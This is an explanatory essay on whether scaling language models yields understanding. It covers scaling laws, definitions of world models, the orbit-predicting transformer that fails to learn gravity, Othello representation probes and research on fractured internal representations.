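# Does scaling AI produce understanding, and should its learning be shaped?

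## What scaling is, what understanding could mean, and where people disagree

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means making a learning system larger, or giving it more data, computing power or kinds of input, without changing its basic method. Scaling accounts for much of the progress in language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether scaling alone produces understanding, and about how far developers should steer what a system learns. Language models now do work that many experts had thought out of reach, including proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the dispute is about what that success shows.

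### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths called weights or parameters. The model learns from text rather than following rules that engineers write by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

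During training, the network forms representations, which are patterns of internal activity that encode its input. In a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and deeper ones to faces. These features arise because they reduce errors, without an engineer choosing them.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not much use as an assistant until developers post-train it. They train it further on selected examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where one exists, as for maths problems or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer,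 rather than from size alone. The best-known scaling laws don't cover these sources of improvement, because they describe only pretraining.

### What a scaling law forecasts

Researchers track pretraining by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a strikingly regular curve. Where neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, the curve is

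$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. This is a power law, so multiplying $N$ by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting value of $N$. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Suppose the loss was 3.00, meaning the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 1 in 20. After the doubling, the loss is 2.85, or about 1 in 17. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many. The laws for data and computing power have the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports that each doubling of model or dataset size yields an improvement of a few per cent.

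*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a later version of the law, in which the loss is $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but $E$ stays constant and sets a floor on the loss. One can read $E$ as the loss from the parts of text that no predictor could foresee, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character. People found these laws by measuring, and it is still unclear why the loss should follow a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out.

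These formulas describe only prediction error, or loss, and have no term for arithmetic, physics or any other ability. Abilities don't always improve predictably as the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse. Results also depended on details of the experimental set-up. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an erratic one in another's.

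By contrast, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the mix of training data stays fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. On that view, the data determine which abilities a model gains as its loss falls, and the scaling law determines how much compute each gain takes. The two findings are compatible. Loss can be a good guide to which of today's models are equally able and still a poor guide to what the next one will be able to do, because the relationship between loss and ability differs from task to task, and ability may not always improve as loss falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a partial reason: loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide large changes on the few tokens a task depends on.

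### Three senses of understanding

People who argue about whether a model "understands" often mean different things by the word. Take a taxi driver in a medium-sized town.

The driver may understand the town in the sense of correct performance, which means taking the right streets on any of the usual trips. The driver could do this from a memorised list of trips.

The driver may also have an internal model of what produces the right answers, something like a mental map of the streets, junctions and one-way signs. The driver then works out each trip from the map instead of looking it up.

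There is also transfer to new tasks that depend on the same facts. When the bridge closes, the driver can use the layout of the town to find a detour nobody has asked for before. The driver can also use it to tell a friend which of two flats is closer to the school, though neither task was part of the job.

A driver can have one of the three without the others. The driver with the list performs perfectly until the bridge closes. A driver with a good map may still make careless mistakes, and may never think of using the map to advise the friend. Which driver turns up doesn't matter to a passenger on a usual trip, but it matters a great deal to someone who must rely on the driver in a flood.

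Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turned the idea of an internal model into something that experimenters can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the process of observation that turns it into input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns input into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simplified description of the world, $\varphi(w)$, that a simple function $g$ can read off from the network's insides:

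$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

For the driver, $\varphi$ is the surveyor's street map and $g$ is a simple way of reading the same map out of the driver's brain. Two conditions keep the definition from being trivial. First, $g$ must be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a complicated function could do the modelling itself. Second, an equally simple function must fail to recover the map from the raw input, since otherwise the network did not have to learn it. To check that the network uses the map, experimenters can also alter its internal activity and see whether the output changes. The definition covers only the present state of the world, while a full world model would also include how actions change that state.

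Li and colleagues refuse to infer from good results alone that a program has a model of what it predicts. They observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game.

### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

The main argument that scaling is enough to produce understanding starts from the difficulty of prediction. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind this remark and calls it the compression hypothesis. Developers judge a model on text it has never seen, so memorising the training text helps little. To do well, the model must compress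 the training text by replacing many particular cases with fewer regularities that also cover new ones. On this view, the best compression is a working model of whatever generated the text, so pushing the loss low enough must produce a model of the world.

The taxi driver example shows why this is attractive. In a town with 1,000 addresses, a driver would have to memorise almost half a million trips, one for each pair of addresses, whereas learning the map requires only the streets. As the number of trips grows, getting them right takes far less memory with the map.

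But inferring that a rule is true because it is simpler requires an extra assumption. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the mathematical guarantees in this area concern a technical kind of simplicity, roughly how many different patterns a family of rules could be made to fit. Those guarantees don't imply that the simplest rule simulates the real process. They do accept that some networks build partial models, and cite one that learned to play Othello from lists of moves and came to represent the board.

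The main argument against scale starts from the fact that many different internal rules can yield the same predictions. For example, a network learning to turn statements into questions should turn "the dog can swim" into "can the dog swim?". One rule that works is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. Another is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for short sentences like this one. For "the dog that is barking can swim", the first rule produces an ungrammatical question, but a network that has seen only short sentences has no evidence against that rule. Similarly, a network in physics predicted orbits well without learning the law of gravity.

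Linguists have studied the question-forming case in real networks. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recount in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that early experiments produced networks with a shallow rule based on word order. Later experiments used the same training data with a different, more realistic training objective, and those models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Because the training data were the same, the difference came from the learner's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to learn when its data allow several. The choice of objective can change that bias.

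A defender of scale can answer that more data will eventually include the long sentences, which will eliminate the wrong rule. This is often right, but it depends on whether the cases that expose a wrong rule appear at all, and appear often enough to matter, since the loss is an average and rare mistakes barely change it. The disagreement is more about how often such cases appear than about the nature of statistics.

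Futrell and Mahowald rightly reject some critics' stronger claim that a system trained on strings of words can capture only strings of words. Children learn language from sound, yet they can represent more than sounds. Training on text neither guarantees nor rules out an internal model, so finding out whether a particular network has one requires looking inside it and testing it on new tasks.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

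Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two meanings of "scaling works." The weak scaling hypothesis is that the loss falls as a power law as developers use more computing power for training. Finding that the loss stops falling would refute it, but so far it has held up well. They think it is of little interest on its own, since nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do.

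The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge, unexpectedly, as the loss falls. This is the version that investors and philosophers care about. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute it as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a large model lacks some ability, the believer can always say that the next one will have it. (Some of the sudden jumps that believers cite also vanish when researchers score the same answers differently.)

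The underlying problem is measurement. Psychologists trust intelligence tests for people partly because a person's scores on different tests correlate, which suggests that the tests measure one underlying thing. A language model's scores need not correlate in this way, so an IQ of 150 may mean very little for a model. The two philosophers conclude that the tests were designed for humans, not that machines lack intelligence. They propose predicting which ability will appear at which model size, then checking. This seems right, but it means their complaint applies only to forecasts. An ability that a model has already shown needs explaining whether or not anyone predicted it.

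### Sutton's lesson and LeCun's dissent

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) gave the classic argument for relying on scale rather than building human knowledge into AI systems. He drew it from seventy years of AI research. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what strong players know. Two decades later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features displaced hand-designed edge detectors.

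Sutton sees one pattern in all of this. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and pleases them. Then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes their system, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

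The record is impressive, but it shows only that these systems perform well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining vast numbers of positions, so we can infer little from its win about whether it had an internal model of chess in any richer sense. Sutton's essay also contains an exception. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in an image. That assumption is also human knowledge, though of a very general sort.

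Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional network in the late 1980s, is now the most prominent critic of scaling models on text. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. At a Paris conference in July, LeCun argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI is building systems that learn to predict the physical world and the results of actions in it.

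LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that language models excel at code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is far harder to predict (relayed from The Korea Herald by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). A teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help.

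LeCun already accepts that models are good at mathematics, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute his position. But the position would become as hard to refute as the strong scaling hypothesis if every field that language models master were afterwards counted as a field of predictable sequences. Driving is a better test because LeCun has named it beforehand. The comparison with a teenager is still loose, because a teenager has spent more than a decade seeing and moving before the first lesson, though LeCun would say that this is exactly his point.

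### Three points at which developers shape learning

Sutton and LeCun both want machines to learn for themselves, and both make choices about how machines do so. Shaping, in the broad sense, is any deliberate choice that constrains or steers what a system learns. Developers can make such choices at three points.

One is design, which covers the network's structure and training objective. Some design choices have surprisingly little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that making a network deeper or wider, at a fixed number of parameters, changed the loss by only a few per cent over a wide range. The question-forming networks show that changing the objective can strongly affect which rule a network learns. In his programme, LeCun is betting on design and data together.

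Developers also shape learning through data. They remove duplicates and harmful content, balance topics and sources, and sometimes take out dangerous knowledge before training begins. In reinforcement learning, whoever sets the reward decides which behaviour becomes more likely.

At any of these points the target may be a capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries a task, or a disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Anthropic, which makes Claude, openly aims at dispositions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and conduct the company wants from its model. They warn that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, might generalise to protecting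 itself at the user's expense. The example is a conjecture from a company with a product to sell, but it fits the point about rival rules, that the same training examples are compatible with more than one lesson.

Askell and Carlsmith also hold that a developer cannot avoid shaping a model's character, since "even inaction is a kind of action". This is hard to deny for the three points above, because a developer who adds no rules of conduct still decides which text to collect and which answers to reward. A model that learns from human writing will pick up habits from it either way.

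## A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This geometry let astronomers forecast planetary positions very accurately, but they could not use it to explain why orbits had that shape or to work out much else. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravity later explained the ellipses and also gave the forces between bodies. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws behind them. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned gravity.

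### Training on simulated orbits

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn these positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate axis, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It received only positions, never masses, velocities or forces. The transformer had 109 million parameters and a training set of 20 billion tokens.

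The transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead. If understanding means performing correctly, this network understood orbits.

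The simulation left out the planets' tiny pull on one another, so every orbit was in effect a perfect ellipse. A rule that works out the ellipse and continues it is therefore right on every training trajectory, however many there are.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues studied what the network learns next, rather than looking for gravity inside it. Their reasoning starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for some inputs and must guess the rest. If every possible rule were equally likely to have produced those answers, no way of guessing would beat any other on average, because for each rule that continues the data one way, another continues it the opposite way. A learner can do well on some rules only by doing badly on others, and its inductive bias determines which rules it does well on.

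A world model narrows down the possible rules for an unfamiliar quantity. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and sees a few values of the quantity will first try rules that depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in the same way.

To run the probe, researchers choose a world model to test for and create a small set of examples whose labels depend only on the state of that world. They train a copy of the network on these examples and record what it predicts for other inputs. They repeat this with new labels, 100 times in these experiments, starting from the original network each time. The probe measures whether the predictions follow the states, not whether they are accurate, because there may be more than one legitimate way to extend the labels.

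Write $\varphi(x)$ for the state that an input $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ for the prediction of a copy trained on the dataset $D$. When labels are 0 or 1, the two measures are

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big)$$

A toy case shows how they work. A counter stands on a line of three positions, starting at position 1, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. "Right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. In each round the experimenter gives every position a label, 0 or 1, and trains a copy of the network on a few other sequences with those labels. Suppose four rounds, covering each combination of labels for positions 2 and 3 once, give these predictions:

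| Round | True label of position 2 | True label of position 3 | Prediction for "right, stay" | Prediction for "right, right, left" | Prediction for "right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sequences that end at position 2 get the same prediction in three rounds out of four, so the network scores 0.75 for respecting state. A perfect learner would score 1. The predictions differ in round 2, where the copy treats "right, right, left" as if the last step had not happened.

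In two pairs, the sequences end in different positions, so four rounds give eight comparisons. The predictions differ in three of them, so the score for distinguishing state is 0.375. A perfect learner would score 0.5 here, because the two positions share a label in half the rounds. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both measures because a network that gave every input the same answer would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states.

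Two orbits almost never share exactly the same state, so the researchers used a graded version of the procedure. The labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For comparison, they also ran the procedure on a simple learner given the true state. The transformer's predictions did not match that learner's. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

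### A different law for every sample

The researchers also tested directly whether the transformer had learned gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. They trained the transformer further on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

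They then trained the model on 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the size of the force, and used symbolic regression to search for the formula that best fit the results. They ran this search on five different samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \dfrac{r\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)}{1+m_2\,r}$ |
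| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion. Symbolic regression returns its best fit even when the numbers follow no law, so a network that simply predicted forces badly would also yield five unrelated formulas. It is safer to conclude that the predictions followed no stable law.

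The search itself worked, finding Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to the simple learner that had the true state. The comparison favors that learner, though, because it was given the masses and distances, whereas the transformer had to infer them.

A light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone barely reveal a planet's mass, and nobody could calculate the force without it. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. Within a system, only the distance changes. They also trained a second transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still the wrong law, although this force at least weakens with distance.

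### Lattices and Othello

The result might be specific to orbits, so Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two simpler worlds. One was a lattice like the toy line above, with two to five positions. The other was the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data list only the squares played, so a network has to infer the colours from the moves.

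The team trained five types of network on each world. On the five-position line, every type's top prediction was legal every time, and in Othello the transformer's was legal 99.9% of the time. The probe gave these scores for the transformer:

| World | Training before the probe | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-position line | None | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Five-position line | Next-move prediction | 0.483 | 0.677 |
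| Othello | None | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Next-move prediction | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves on the line made the transformer better at treating equivalent sequences alike, though it stayed far from perfect. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not help it respect state and made it clearly worse at distinguishing state. The type of network also mattered. On the line, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary) scored 0.782 and 0.921 after the same training. A running summary suits a task in which the state changes a little with each token, so the LSTM's design, rather than its data, seems to have brought it closer to the right model.

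If the Othello networks do not extrapolate from the board, they might extrapolate from something coarser. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict moves gains nothing at that point by telling them apart. To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had kept just enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

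The probe's results were consistent with this. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.458 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones. All five types of network showed such a gap, but the gap explains only a small part of the failure. The transformer's overall score was 0.624, almost the same as for pairs with different moves, so pairs with the same moves must have been rare in the test, and most of its confusions were between boards with different legal moves.

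Learning to predict moves did help the networks with new tasks when they had enough training on those tasks. The researchers trained them to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The other four types of network also benefited from learning to predict moves first. The probe shows only that a network given just 100 examples does not reliably generalise by board position.

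### The board inside the network

Earlier work on Othello seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games, then trained small classifiers to read the board from its internal activity. The best classifiers got 1.7% of squares wrong, against about 26% on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the internal activity so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still almost always predicted legal moves in those games, so memorisation cannot explain its skill.

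Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, storing each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. With that change, a plain weighted sum recovers up to 99.6% of squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the board one could guess without working out any changes of colour, and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest in this mine-and-yours form. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

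These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues because the experiments test different things. Reading the board from a network shows that the information is there, and editing the network's representation of the board shows that the network uses it to choose the next move. Neither shows that the network will rely on the board when it learns something new from a few examples.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training produces this uneven representation of the board. Training directly strengthens the representation of squares that affect which moves are currently legal, because representing them well reduces the error on the next move. For the other squares, the researchers could not distinguish this direct effect from zero. Training still supports those squares indirectly, though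 more weakly, because later predictions use earlier computations and the same weights operate throughout the game. An ability the network needs at move 30 is therefore also active at move 12. As a result, the network stores the whole board but stores the currently relevant squares more robustly.

The network also uses more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often identifies the legal moves before it has worked out the full board position, presumably by some shortcut. When Li and colleagues defined a world model in 2025, they allowed for such mixtures, in which a real internal model explains only part of what a network does.

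Other tests have found where the mixture fails. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that an Othello network gives to illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice. This total stays low for most of the game but rises to about 7% near the end. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 networks against automated opponents designed to expose their errors. For most of the networks, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time. Ordinary games seldom reach the positions where these errors appear.

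### Three constraints that changed what the network learned

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) revisited the orbits and traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their embeddings start out no more alike than those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

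The transformer that Vafa and colleagues released had done so only roughly. The best linear readout of the coordinates from its embeddings had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The overall order of the bins was right, but the fine detail was poor, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs an accurate map to work out distances, and needs distances to find an inverse-square law. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the same network predicted positions very precisely and so must handle fine detail somehow. Liu and colleagues also accept that a better map might exist in a form that a linear readout misses.

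To see what a good map requires, they trained many small transformers on an easier problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. Over that range of experiments, the error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the bins multiplies the error by $2^{1.33}$, or about 2.5. To cancel that, the data must grow by a factor $k$ with $k^{1.15} = 2^{1.33}$, which gives $k = 2^{1.33/1.15} \approx 2.2$. Finer bins therefore need more than a proportional increase in data. Longer embeddings did not help beyond a length of about eight numbers.

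The formula holds only for small experiments, with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the orbit network's error was 0.14. Some of that gap may come from the difference between swinging points and planets. But Liu and colleagues also found that, with 7,000 bins, the gains from adding data shrank markedly as the dataset grew. In their experiments, cutting the number of bins improved the map far more than enlarging the network did.

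The simplest remedy is to replace the bins with ordinary numerical coordinates, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors build up. When a network forecasts many steps ahead, it takes its own predictions as input, and small mistakes grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every training set size they tried.

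Even then, the network learned Kepler's model rather than Newton's when given the previous 100 positions as input. It represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force of gravity less well (about 0.9). When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

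$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a(\vec r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The difference between the last two positions gives the velocity, and the acceleration $\vec a$ depends only on where the planet is now. A network can fit a curve to a long history of positions, but with only two points it has little to fit, and the direct way to predict well is to compute the acceleration.

The same equation makes the finding less surprising. Anyone who has the last two positions and a correct prediction of the next one can recover the acceleration by subtraction, so a network that does this task well will almost necessarily represent something close to the force. The task was also easier than the original because every planet circled a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear readouts rather than the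 inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that the short-memory network would learn new physical quantities from a few examples.

The networks with long inputs, which had learned Kepler's ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately than those that represented Newton's forces, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked one that had learned the shape of the orbits rather than the forces that produce them.

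### What a later replication found

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the original result in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained a transformer of the same size, with the same 7,000 bins, but on only 100,000 one-planet systems, and then trained it further on a small number of true forces. They scored the direction of its force predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain transformer averaged 0.34, reproducing the original failure.

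They also tried several ways of building physics in. The best for force directions measured positions relative to the star and also trained the network to predict how its internal activity changes as a planet moves. This raised the average for force directions to 0.54, though the comparison rests on a single training run. Other constraints improved the forecasts without teaching the network forces. For example, having the network also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut the average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14, although results varied widely between runs. Force directions were almost unchanged at 0.36. Training on the true forces from the start gave worse results than the plain transformer. Force directions were slightly worse, at 0.28, and the average squared error in position was more than four times as large, though this too varied widely between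 runs.

One constraint even made forecasts worse outside the training conditions. A module that computed each body's motion from its position relative to the others gave the best forecasts for one planet. For four planets, the network's errors were hundreds of times larger with the module than without it. So a network given correct physics may not use it, and any benefit may not last when conditions change.

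### How far the result reaches

Vafa and colleagues have a clear counterexample to the claim that reducing prediction error far enough must produce a model of whatever generated the data. Their model predicted orbits with very low error but had not learned the laws of motion. Training on more orbits of the same kind would probably not have changed this, since a rule that merely continues ellipses predicts every perfect ellipse correctly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, mild constraints produced a representation of force that training on 20 billion tokens had not. Limiting the input to two positions builds in human knowledge, which Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* advises against. But the assumption it builds in, that the future depends only on the recent past, is about as general as the one behind convolution, which Sutton accepts.

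The counterexample does not show that scaling fails in general. These networks are thousands of times smaller than leading language models, and nobody in these studies trained a much larger one on orbits. They also learned from one narrow kind of data. A language model's training text covers tides, satellites and falling apples as well as planets, and a rule that only continues ellipses would fail on most of it.

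Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of such broadly trained systems. They gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked them to fill in the other forces. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. In the example they print, the pattern can be found by multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun, which gives the same value, about 0.0212, every time, as an inverse-square law requires. Most of the models' answers were still poor.

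Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models, so they either failed to recognise that it applied or made mistakes in the hundreds of calculations. The experiment cannot show which. It covered only five solar systems, and it left out the full probe because applying the models to that many new datasets would have been expensive. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the test is weak evidence about how current systems would perform on the same numbers.

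## Whether internal representations improve as models grow

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that a model that performs better must also have better internal representations, a belief they call representational optimism. If that belief were true, the faults of the orbit network, which was small and trained on narrow data, might disappear in larger systems. The paper's main evidence is a pair of tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull in very different ways.

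### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network draws a single image. It takes the position of one pixel (two coordinates and the distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can also record the activity of each neuron (a computing unit in the network) at every pixel and display the values as an image, which shows everything that neuron does. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

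The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next generation by changing connection weights and occasionally adding neurons. The site set no target. Visitors picked whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent happened to produce a skull.

Kumar and colleagues made the second skull by training a network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of each pixel in the Picbreeder skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and the trained network's picture looks identical to the original.

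The two networks represent the skull very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single neuron can produce this symmetry by applying a bell curve to the horizontal coordinate, which gives the same value at equal distances on either side of the centre. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network builds its skull from irregular patterns, and the two halves match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

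Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, such as when the kind of object changes the count. In the ideal case, which they call unified and factored, each concept has one mechanism and the mechanisms do not interfere. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations even when performance is excellent.

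The difference appeared when Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the image still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight smears the image and almost always breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, and published the full set. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, saying that two representations can match on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

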